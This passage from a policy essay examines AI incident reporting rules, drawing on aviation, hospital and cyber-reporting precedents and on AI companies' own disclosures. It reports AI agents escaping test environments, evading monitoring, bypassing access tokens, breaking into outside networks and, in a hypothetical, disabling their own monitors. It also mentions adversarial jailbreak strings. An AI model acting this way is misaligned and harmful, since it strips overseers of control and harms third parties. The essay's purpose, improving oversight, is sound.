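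NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* argues that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends, although the agency often took several days to follow up. It estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. The agency's chief counsel said the broader aim was to make America "a more welcoming environment" for new vehicle technology, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

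NHTSA keeps the older files in a public archive, so researchers can still use them. But if the number of reports fell after the changes took effect in June 2025, researchers would have to work out how much of the fall was due to the new rules. NHTSA could make these changes without Congress because it had written the order itself. An AI agency could do the same unless Congress wrote the duty to publish, and the main contents of each record, into the statute.

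### What companies and volunteers already publish

After the wiki incident became public, OpenAI set out a plan for voluntary disclosure on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, the company wrote that outsiders should be able to check the evidence behind decisions about how AI develops. By 16 October, OpenAI's website described 19 incidents. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later.

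Anthropic also publishes incident reports. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and bypassing a fee or an access token to reach data. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved and left out some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but outsiders cannot check whether they justify each omission.

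Both companies also decide which incidents to disclose. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had escaped test environments, tried to avoid monitoring or otherwise misbehaved. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, some attempts failed, and most are not known to have harmed anyone. But outsiders cannot check whether the companies chose the right incidents to publish.

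The AI Incident Database, which collects mainly news reports, covers a much wider range of harms. Its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page showed entries numbered up to 1697 in September 2026. The database added 148 entries from May to July, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). Of these, 27 involved scams and impersonation, while only 11 involved AI agents, cybersecurity or related misuse. Someone studying frontier models would have to search through many entries about fake videos and invented legal citations.

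The database's growth also depends on where its editors look. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, then searched older local coverage for more. The resulting cluster of entries does not show that Kosovo has an unusual number of AI incidents. The increase from the 109 entries that Atherton's previous roundup records for the preceding three months does not show that AI became more dangerous, either.

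The OECD's monitor also relies on news coverage, which it sorts into 14 themes, according to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026). Its automated classification can be too inclusive. In one entry, the software classified a serious harm as an AI incident even though the harm came from technology platforms' failure to use AI tools against child sexual exploitation.

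There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many incidents either collection misses. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the AI Incident Database probably undercounts incidents because it depends on public media reports. The database could not have recorded the false murder tip in July, for example, because Anthropic did not find the tip until late September.

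### When more reports mean a safer company

Even a complete set of reports could mislead people who simply counted them. When NHTSA first published its crash data in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems. But Tesla had many cars using such a system and could detect crashes remotely, whereas some other manufacturers might learn of a crash only if the owner told them. NHTSA warns that a company with better data recording may report more crashes, and it does not require companies to disclose how far their vehicles travel.

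The FDA's count of 2.4 million glucose-meter reports over two decades may likewise be a poor measure of the meters' quality. The agency pointed out that about 10 per cent of Americans have diabetes and that most of them use a meter several times a day.

The number of AI incidents a company reports depends heavily on how hard it looks, and a company that never searches might report none. After finding a fourth break-in that its first search had missed, Anthropic widened the search more than 3,000-fold, to about 481 million records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these records for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the flagged records. The company found no more cases as serious as the first four.

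The safer of two companies could have more incident reports. Suppose that BigLab and QuietLab, two of the invented companies from earlier sections, must both report every incident they detect, and that their agents do similar work.

| One year | BigLab | QuietLab |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that agents ran | 20 million | 2 million |
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 40 |
| Share that the company detected | 80% | 25% |
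| Incidents reported | 80 | 10 |
| Reports per million agent hours | 4 | 5 |
| Estimated incidents per million agent hours | 5 | 20 |

A newspaper that counted reports would conclude that BigLab was eight times as dangerous as QuietLab. Dividing by agent hours removes most of the error, because BigLab's agents ran for ten times as many hours. But the two companies then look almost equally safe, even though QuietLab's agents cause incidents four times as often as BigLab's.

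The remaining error comes from undetected incidents. The public would not know how many incidents had happened, but an auditor could estimate each company's detection rate by planting 100 simulated incidents in its logs. If BigLab's monitoring flagged 80 of them and QuietLab's flagged 25, the agency could multiply each company's agent hours by its detection rate. That gives 16 million effectively monitored hours for BigLab and 500,000 for QuietLab. Dividing the reports by those figures gives the correct rates of 5 and 20 incidents per million hours.

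QuietLab's estimate is less certain because it is based on only ten reports. If incidents happen independently and the detection rates are right, the 95 per cent range is roughly 10 to 37 incidents per million hours for QuietLab and 4 to 6 for BigLab. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

The choice of denominator also affects how carefully companies look for incidents. If the agency published only the number of reports, BigLab could improve its reputation by searching its logs less carefully. If it also published agent hours and detection rates, BigLab would lose that advantage, and QuietLab would have a reason to improve its monitoring.

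These figures could still mislead, because real incidents may be harder to spot than planted ones, and a company could lower its rate by running agents for thousands of hours on easy tasks. The agency would therefore need separate figures for different kinds of work, especially for tests that tempt a model to misbehave. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of tests, according to Mills, but Anthropic had designed those tests so that the model could complete the task only by escaping.

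## Whether publicity would discourage candid reporting

The comparison of BigLab and QuietLab assumed that both companies reported every incident they detected. Critics of public records doubt that companies would do so once customers, rivals and lawyers could read the reports.

Hoefer, who favours incident reporting, acknowledges the difficulty. A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguard fell short. Other developers need those facts to prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use them against the company.

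Suppose an engineer at BigLab writes in May that agents in one test can reach live websites. Nobody fixes the problem, and in August an agent breaks into a hospital's network. An honest report would mention the May message. The hospital's lawyers could then argue that BigLab had ignored a known danger, a regulator could cite the message to justify a fine, and a rival could show it to BigLab's customers.

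If BigLab expects its incident reports to be published, it can protect itself before it files anything. It can search fewer logs, ask its engineers to discuss the cause by phone instead of in writing, and classify the next event as a minor test fault that the law doesn't cover. It can do all this without lying, but the agency and BigLab's own engineers would learn less.

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes the recent test failures to faulty environments that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented. If that is right, companies have more reason to fear reporting candidly, because negligence is easier to prove when a company ignored a well-known standard than when it failed to foresee something new.

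Fear of disclosure already discourages companies from reporting candidly on data breaches. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers, investigators and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) and found that lawyers often told breach investigators to leave recommendations out of their written reports, or not to write a report at all. Written reports can end up with plaintiffs. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give its outside investigator's report to customers who were suing over a breach.

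Those lawyers mainly feared what a court would do with a report, and Congress can limit that while still letting the public read it. Anyone can read the NTSB's final report on a plane crash, for example, but federal law bars plaintiffs from using it as evidence in a suit for damages. The same rule for an AI agency's findings would remove part of the legal risk of publication, though not the risk to a company's reputation.

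Companies can also be slow to report incidents when they don't have to make them public. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. No US law clearly required either company to publish anything.

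### Confidential reporting in aviation

Supporters of confidentiality usually cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System first. It grew out of the 1974 crash near Dulles, in which a TWA crew repeated a mistake that United had warned only its own pilots about. The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead.

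A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip. Analysts read it and may phone the reporter for details. They then return the strip, stamped with the date, and keep no record of the name. If the report reveals a hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA can alert the FAA without identifying anyone.

The returned strip also has legal value. If the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days and the FAA learns of it from another source, the FAA can still record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* lists crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders as exclusions. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

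The system has received roughly 100,000 reports a year in recent years and more than two million since 1976. That shows people will use such a channel, but not how many would have reported without the protection.

In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for aviation staff, protected those who reported from punishment, and exempted the reports from its public-records law. Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Between 40 and 50 of them concerned aircraft that had come too close together, about three times as many as before. Because Denmark introduced the duty, the immunity and the secrecy together, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from secrecy. The European Union later adopted a similar combination. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the EU's aviation rules as proof that a duty to report is compatible with non-punitive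 treatment.

### The privilege for hospital safety work

American hospitals have a stronger legal protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send accounts of errors to a patient safety organisation, a body that the government lists to collect and analyse them. The accounts and the analysis are privileged, so a court generally cannot order the hospital to hand them over or admit them as evidence. They are also exempt from FOIA, and anyone who leaks them can be fined.

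The privilege does not cover the original facts, so an injured patient can still obtain the medical chart and question the surgeon under oath. It also does not cover records that a hospital must keep to meet other legal requirements. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not use the privilege to withhold incident reports that state law required.

The evidence that this privilege produces more reports is weak. In a 2019 survey by the health department's inspector general, only 59 per cent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Nearly all of those found it valuable, but that measures their satisfaction rather than how much they reported.

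Studies of reporting rates are less encouraging. In 2012 the inspector general reported on Medicare patients harmed in hospital in October 2008. Staff had not entered 86 per cent of the events in the hospitals' own incident systems. They had not considered 61 per cent of all events reportable, and the other 25 per cent were of kinds they usually reported. A follow-up found that hospitals had still missed half of the harm to patients in October 2018. Hospitals changed in many other ways over that decade, so the improvement is weak evidence about whether the privilege helped.

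Experience at Veterans Affairs hospitals suggests that other factors affect reporting more than confidentiality does. Federal law had kept the hospitals' quality reviews confidential since 1980, yet staff reported few errors until around 2000, when the department introduced a new safety programme with clearer definitions, training and less blame. Within about a year and a half, reports rose thirtyfold, and reports of the most serious close calls rose 900-fold from a tiny base. Confidentiality may have been necessary for that increase, but it had not been enough on its own in the previous twenty years.

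Given the 61 per cent figure, a clear list of reportable events could matter as much for an AI agency as a promise of secrecy, because engineers won't report an event they don't recognise as reportable, however well they are protected.

### Legal protection for cyber reports and for Moran's AI reports

Hospitals and pilots mostly report by choice, but the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) protects reports that companies have to make. It gives operators in sectors such as energy, banking and water 72 hours to report a substantial cyberattack to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

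Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act copies much of CIRCIA's approach, as its text from the U.S. House of Representatives shows.

| | CIRCIA | Moran's bill (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Public-records requests | Exempt from FOIA and from state and local laws | The same |
| Lawyer–client privilege and trade secrets | Filing a report waives neither | The same |
| Use in court | Bars the report and anything created solely to prepare it | The same, in cases against the developer that filed it |
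| Use by regulators | No action against the company based solely on the report, with an exception for regulators that accept it as meeting their own rules | No regulation of the developer or enforcement against it, except to address a serious risk or enforce the reporting duty |
| If a company fails to report | CISA can subpoena the information, which then loses these protections | Fines of up to $2 million a day; no stated loss of protection |

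The word "solely" leaves a large gap in both. An analysis that BigLab's engineers write to fix a test environment is not created solely for the government, so the hospital that BigLab's agent attacked could demand it in a lawsuit. Moran's bill protects the account that BigLab sends to Washington, but BigLab's lawyers would still have a reason to keep the internal analysis short. A privilege modeled on the one for hospitals would cover more of that analysis, but would make it somewhat harder for victims to prove what happened.

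The limit on regulators in Moran's bill could cause more trouble. No government could use a developer's submission "to regulate" that developer, but any agency could use it to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. An emergency order would probably fit this exception. But if BigLab's report led to a lasting rule that required every developer to cut off internet access during certain tests, the rule might not fit, because it would also regulate BigLab. CIRCIA avoids this problem by expressly allowing reports to inform general cybersecurity rules, and Moran's bill needs a similar sentence.

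Moran preserves liability for the underlying incident when someone can prove it with information obtained independently of the report. This limit is sensible, but it works only if independent evidence exists. The victim of a break-in has its own network records, but if an agent misled its developer inside a test environment, the developer may hold the only evidence.

CIRCIA also has a useful incentive that Moran's bill lacks. A company that reports on time keeps its protections, while one that waits for a subpoena loses them and risks a referral to prosecutors. Moran could add this incentive by limiting the bill's protections to reports filed by the deadline, with an exception for companies that had monitored their systems reasonably and found the incident late.

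CIRCIA offers almost no evidence on candour because its duty to report begins only when a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. Even on that timetable, the protections would have been in use for only a few months by December 2026. Anyone citing CIRCIA as a working precedent should check whether the rule is in force. An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, already protects companies that share technical signs of an attack. It is due to expire on 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

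The White House is trying to encourage reports without new legislation. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the task force discussed on 12 November how operators of critical infrastructure could describe attacks without fearing legal consequences. The task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report in good faith, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies account relayed in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

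Accounts differ on who would benefit from the recommendation. The Center's version describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks, while Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes relief for AI companies. Under the Center's version, Hugging Face would qualify after the July break-in, but OpenAI, whose models carried it out, might not. Under either version, the recommendation could not stop a private lawsuit or bind a state attorney general.

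Broader immunity would meet resistance inside the administration. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not act as a liability shield for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

### How well the precedents fit AI developers

US aviation keeps near-miss reports confidential but investigates accidents publicly. A pilot who lands on the wrong runway can report it to NASA in confidence. If the plane hits another plane, the NTSB investigates and publishes its findings, and the report to NASA gives the pilot no immunity. The board still withholds cockpit voice recordings and releases only a transcript of the relevant parts. The aviation precedent therefore supports protecting some reports but offers little support for sealing all of them, as Moran's bill would.

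The nuclear industry likewise has both public notices that name the plant and private evaluations by its own institute. Operators still phone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report events despite the publicity, perhaps because its inspectors work at the plants and would probably notice if an operator hid one.

NASA's system also protects individuals. Removing a name does far more to hide one of over 800,000 licensed American pilots than one of a handful of frontier AI developers. An engineer at BigLab is like the pilot and deserves similar protection, but BigLab itself is more like the airline.

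The FAA has a programme that lets airlines avoid fines if they disclose their own violations and fix them. In March 2007, Southwest used the programme to disclose that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 planes. It then kept flying them for about another week, on 1,451 flights, with an FAA supervisor's approval. Inspections later found cracks in six of the planes. The public learned about the flights a year later, after two FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress. The airline had been candid, at least at first, but because the disclosure was confidential, nobody outside the airline and the FAA could see that the regulator was letting the danger continue.

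Supporters of publication also argue that companies don't need encouragement to report what the law requires. This argument is stronger for facts that can be checked than for analysis. For example, the threat of a fine can make BigLab report that an agent entered a hospital's network on a certain date, because the hospital's records can prove it. The same threat can't easily get BigLab to share its engineers' best guess about the cause, since nobody can prove what they would have written under different rules. It therefore makes sense to require and publish the basic facts while giving the analysis more protection.

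### GovAI's recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, begins with the Hugging Face break-in. The investigations that followed it produced useful lessons, but they were voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered. Kara argues that existing regimes in US states and the EU do not reliably ensure that companies report such incidents, submit to independent investigation or share what they learn.

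Two of the brief's seven recommendations would widen the duty to report, first to near misses and then to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Three concern evidence: governments should require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, specify which data developers must preserve, and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to whoever runs it. Another would require developers to plan how to fix a failure, and someone would check that they had done so and pass the lessons on to the rest of the industry. Finally, the brief recommends that governments pilot safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly.

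The preservation rule would greatly weaken the objection that publicity discourages candid reporting. If the law makes BigLab keep its agents' logs, BigLab gains less by avoiding a written analysis, because an investigator can reconstruct much of the event anyway. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) identifies a weakness in state laws, which require reports but do not specify the evidence that developers must keep.

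Kara also seems right to choose a pilot for safe harbours, given how little the hospital studies prove. An agency could measure the effect by having auditors search a random sample of a company's logs before and after the pilot begins. Suppose they find 40 near misses in each sample, and the company had reported 10 of the first 40 and 30 of the second. Then the protection probably helped, unless the company had improved its monitoring at the same time. If the company still reported only a quarter of its near misses, the government would have given up some of its power to punish companies and gained very little.

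The safe harbour could conflict with the independent investigations. A company might describe a near miss freely because it expects leniency, and an investigator might then decide that the event was serious and publish the findings. Companies would need to know in advance which protections would still apply if an event were investigated.

### Public records for incidents, protected reports for near misses

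A two-track system would try to keep the benefits of both approaches. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, argued in a May 2026 brief that near misses are generally better suited to voluntary sharing and that overly broad triggers for mandatory reporting could discourage it.

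Near-miss reporting can be both mandatory and confidential, as it is in Pennsylvania's hospitals. State law requires hospitals to report near misses as well as serious events, which are those that harm patients, and they file more than 250,000 reports a year. Near-miss reports go only to a patient safety agency that does not regulate hospitals. Reports of serious events also go to the state health department, and the hospital must tell the patient in writing within seven days.

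In an AI version, the public track could cover stolen model weights, serious harm, and any unintended use of an outside system by an agent in training or testing. The company would have 72 hours to report. The agency would publish a short notice naming the company and the model, and would publish its findings later. Plaintiffs could read the findings but could not use them as evidence.

The protected track would cover near misses that stayed inside the company. Reports would be exempt from FOIA, and neither courts nor regulators could use them against a company that filed within ten days, unless it had acted deliberately or ignored an earlier warning. The agency would publish totals and general lessons.

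The protected reports should go to someone other than the regulator. CAISSI could receive them, since it has no power to punish developers. That would no longer work if Congress made CAISSI the regulator, as some of the bills would. Even if CAISSI stayed separate, it would answer to the same leadership as a regulator in the Commerce Department. One of the Energy Department's laboratories would be further removed, more like NASA, which collects aviation safety reports but is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration.

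Companies would have an obvious reason to move events from the public track to the protected one. The table gives some likely disputes.

| Event | Correct track | How a company might argue for the other | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent submits a false form, which goes to spam | Public | Nobody suffered any harm | Network records of the submission |
| An agent enters a supplier's server | Public | The supplier is part of the company's own system | The list of systems approved for the test |
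| A firewall stops an agent's first attempt to leave, but a later one succeeds | Public | The blocked attempt was a separate event | Logs of the whole run |
| A firewall stops the same kind of escape every week | Protected at first, public if the company doesn't fix the cause | Each attempt is new | The dates and causes of earlier reports |
| An agent switches off its monitoring but stays inside the company | Protected, unless customers already use the model | The customers' version is a different model | Tests of both versions |

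The last row is the hardest case. Customers may learn more about a model's safety from a disabled monitor than from a form in a spam folder, even though the disabled monitor affected nobody outside the developer. Waiting until the model has customers gives the developer time to fix the problem privately, but the developer could also delay its report until after the launch. To prevent that, the ten-day deadline would have to run from the event's discovery, regardless of when the model is released.

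The incentive to misfile can be large. Suppose BigLab would lose $30 million in sales if a break-in became public, and the fine for misfiling it as a near miss is $1 million a day. If the agency discovers the misfiling after 90 days, BigLab pays up to $90 million in fines and also loses the sales, for a total of up to $120 million. BigLab would expect to save money by misfiling if it thought the chance of discovery was below one in four.

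The agency would already have any report misfiled on the protected track, so it should be able to correct the error. But if officials can freely move reports to the public track, companies will stop trusting the protected one. A reasonable compromise would let the agency publish the basic facts of the event while keeping the company's analysis protected. The agency would fine the company only if no reasonable person could have chosen the protected track.

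Companies might also use the protected track to hide evidence. BigLab could attach thousands of existing logs to a near-miss report and then claim in court that the law protects those logs. Congress could prevent this by following the hospital privilege, which protects the analysis but leaves the original records available to anyone who could otherwise obtain them.

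## Security risks, trade secrets and other grounds for withholding

Even a short public notice that names the company and the model has to leave some things out. The July FRONTIER Act lists its grounds for redaction together, but they protect different kinds of information for different lengths of time. For example, details of a software flaw may need to stay secret for a few weeks, while an engineer's name may never need to be published.

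### Details that would help someone repeat an attack

Suppose BigLab reports that one of its AI agents entered a hospital's network through a flaw in the hospital's remote-access software. Thousands of other organisations may run the same software. If the agency published the flaw the next day, criminals could use it against them before the software's maker fixed it.

Security researchers handle this problem through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, the maker prepares a fix, and the finder publishes the details after a set time. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If they do, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install it. If they miss the deadline, the team publishes anyway, which gives makers a reason to fix flaws quickly.

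In July 2025, Project Zero also began announcing new reports within about a week, naming the maker, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. An AI agency could do the same. If BigLab filed its report on 1 March, the agency could announce by 8 March that a named model had entered a hospital's network. It would describe the flaw on 1 May if the software's maker released a fix on 1 April, or on 30 May if there were no fix.

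A 90-day disclosure deadline works less well when the weakness is in the model. If a certain wording gets a model to help with a cyberattack, its developer can train it to refuse that wording, but a different one may still work. In 2023, researchers led by Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University generated strings of apparently meaningless text that made freely available models comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on other companies' commercial models. The researchers warned the companies before publishing, and the companies could block those strings, but the same method could produce more, so the underlying weakness would still have been there after 90 days.

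A developer that has already published a model's weights can't make anyone replace the old version with a safer one, so an agency that withheld the details of an attack until everyone had updated would withhold them indefinitely. It could instead describe the kind of failure and the defences outside the model that work against it, such as stricter limits on what an agent can access, while leaving out the exact wording of the attack prompt. It should reconsider that decision every year, because once attackers have found the wording, withholding it mainly hurts defenders.

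### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Flaws in the mathematics behind encryption are harder still, because fixing them can mean replacing software and equipment all over the world.

Disclosing a flaw is easy when nobody yet depends on the system. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that an attacker would now need about 2^38 operations, instead of 2^64, to find a secret key in the smallest test version of HAWK. That is about 67 million times less work. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme from NIST's selection process.

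Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private conversations began in the summer and also involved Google. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

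The July FRONTIER Act would not have required these reports, but Moran's bill, which also covers dangerous abilities, might have.

The public learned on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal offices announced the disclosure and said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the new post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses.

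The officials did not name the affected systems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticises NIST, which sets the civilian standards, for not naming them either, and says the experts who knew had apparently promised to keep quiet. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, lost more than 20 per cent of its value, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). A more specific warning might have caused the same fall, but it would have told other organisations whether they had reason to worry. The secrecy did not last long anyway, as *The New York Times* had identified elliptic-curve cryptography, a very common type, as an area of concern by 7 December (Grubbs, 2026, *Un cri de cœur chiffré*).

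Caution was still justified, because a foreign laboratory that learned an attack existed could work out where to direct its computing power, and no quick fix was available. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027. The NSA's guidance offered a partial solution by listing encryption methods for operators to find and remove. Such a list lets defenders start work without showing attackers which method the labs had weakened, or how.

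The NSA reportedly wanted to control the research as well as the announcement. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the agency's request. The NSA was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work, limits on what commercial users could do, and a right to see significant findings first. VandeHei was less sure that every company had paused. According to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026), the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December.

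In their joint statement, which does not mention a pause, the companies said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that trust in cryptographic systems comes from their surviving attempts to break them, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial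 interest in the subject. Sam Altman sides with the government on who should decide, and called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue", Geo News reports.

Goldwasser's distinction seems right for most research, because defenders need to study attacks to design replacements. Grubbs, also a cryptographer, points out that Anthropic's new safeguards may block some of that work. The company expects them to affect less than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus models, but very few sessions involve cryptography research, so the share of researchers affected could be much higher.

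A reporting law could let the agency delay publication of a method but not stop the research. If the agency could stop the research, a laboratory might protect its project by not looking for weaknesses or not reporting them.

### Defences, model weights and foreign states

A foreign intelligence service could use details such as where BigLab stores its model weights and which alarm detected the last intruder. The agency should keep these details secret until BigLab has replaced the defences they describe.

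Someone who steals a model's weights already knows about the theft, so withholding that fact only keeps it from other people. They need to know because a stolen copy can run without the monitoring and filters on the developer's servers. The best reason to delay an announcement is that it could alert the thief that investigators are watching.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a useful rule for this situation. A public company must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The US attorney general can postpone this for 30 days by stating in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. A second delay can add 30 days, and a third can add 60 in extraordinary national security cases. An official therefore has to take responsibility for each delay, and the company must disclose the attack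 when the time runs out. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had taken call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers. It told the public that July, after the Justice Department had approved two delays.

Without such a rule, the company decides whom to tell about a breach. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the FBI was better placed to check.

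### The agency's database as a target

An agency that collected every developer's incident reports would be an attractive target, because its files could show which defences had failed at each company and which weaknesses had not been fixed.

Hackers have broken into comparable government systems. In January 2024 they entered a system where the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept chemical plants' security plans. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data but warned the plants that the hackers might have seen it. In 2016 hackers entered the SEC's filing system and found companies' unpublished results, which traders used to make more than $4 million.

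The House text of the July FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to set up a secure way to receive IVO assessments and protect the trade secrets in them. Its rulemaking section permits similar procedures for incident reports but doesn't require them. The same is true of secure transfers to state attorneys general, who would each hold another copy that a hacker could steal.

Those state copies also make it harder for a federal agency to hide bad news. A sensible compromise would be for the agency to send states the facts of each incident and let state staff read the sensitive details at a secure federal site.

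The agency could also collect less. BigLab could keep its full logs and send the agency a hash, a short code computed from them. If anyone later changed even one character, the logs would produce a different hash, so an investigator could tell they had been altered. A thief could not reconstruct the logs from the hash. The agency also would not need its own copy of a model's weights, since inspectors could test the model on the company's machines.

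### Trade secrets

Under federal law, a trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because other people don't know it. BigLab's training method would normally qualify, but the date of a break-in almost certainly would not.

The difficult cases arise when the trade secret itself caused the incident. Suppose BigLab invents a training method that rewards agents for finishing quickly, and the agents learn to switch off their monitoring because it slows them down. Other developers need a warning, but BigLab may have spent $200 million on the method. The agency could disclose that rewarding speed led agents to disable their monitoring, but not how the method works. It could also withhold an unreleased model's name until launch or for six months, whichever is shorter. The six-month limit would prevent a company from hiding a model indefinitely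 by never releasing it.

Congress should settle the rules for withholding information before companies file any reports. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered safety data that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. It held that trade secrets can be property, so the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. But Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress had made clear that the agency could disclose it.

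A court can strike down a disclosure law even when companies had advance notice of it. In 2002 a federal appeals court did this to a Massachusetts law that let the state publish tobacco companies' ingredient lists. A requirement to publish a complete training recipe might fail for similar reasons, but a requirement to describe what an agent did carries much less risk of being struck down.

Clear rules would also help the agency's staff. A federal employee who discloses a trade secret without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Nobody faces a similar punishment for withholding too much, so a cautious official will tend to accept a company's doubtful claim of trade secrecy unless the statute expressly authorises publication.

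### Privacy and open criminal cases

An AI agent's logs may contain patients' records, customers' conversations or the name of the engineer who reported the problem. The agency can usually remove these details from the public record without making it less useful, and it should normally keep them private permanently.

In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), the Supreme Court held unanimously that corporations can't claim "personal privacy" under FOIA's exemption for law-enforcement records.

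Criminal investigations call for a shorter delay. If criminals used BigLab's model to attack the hospital, an early notice might lead them to destroy evidence. Prosecutors should be able to postpone publication of the facts that would alert a suspect, but not of the whole record, and should have to renew the request in writing. In the Philadelphia case, the murder was still unsolved, but an agency could have described Anthropic's false tip without revealing anything from the detectives' files.

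### Compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits what the government can make companies say. California once required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated hate speech, disinformation and other disputed categories. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies express views on controversial subjects. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

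The same court has since allowed some other reporting laws. In August 2025 it rejected a free-speech challenge to an Oregon law that requires drug makers to report their prices and explain large increases. That November it temporarily blocked a California law that requires companies to report climate-related financial risks, but allowed a companion law on greenhouse-gas emissions to go ahead. The court did not explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that companies can measure emissions, while a report on future risks depends more on opinion.

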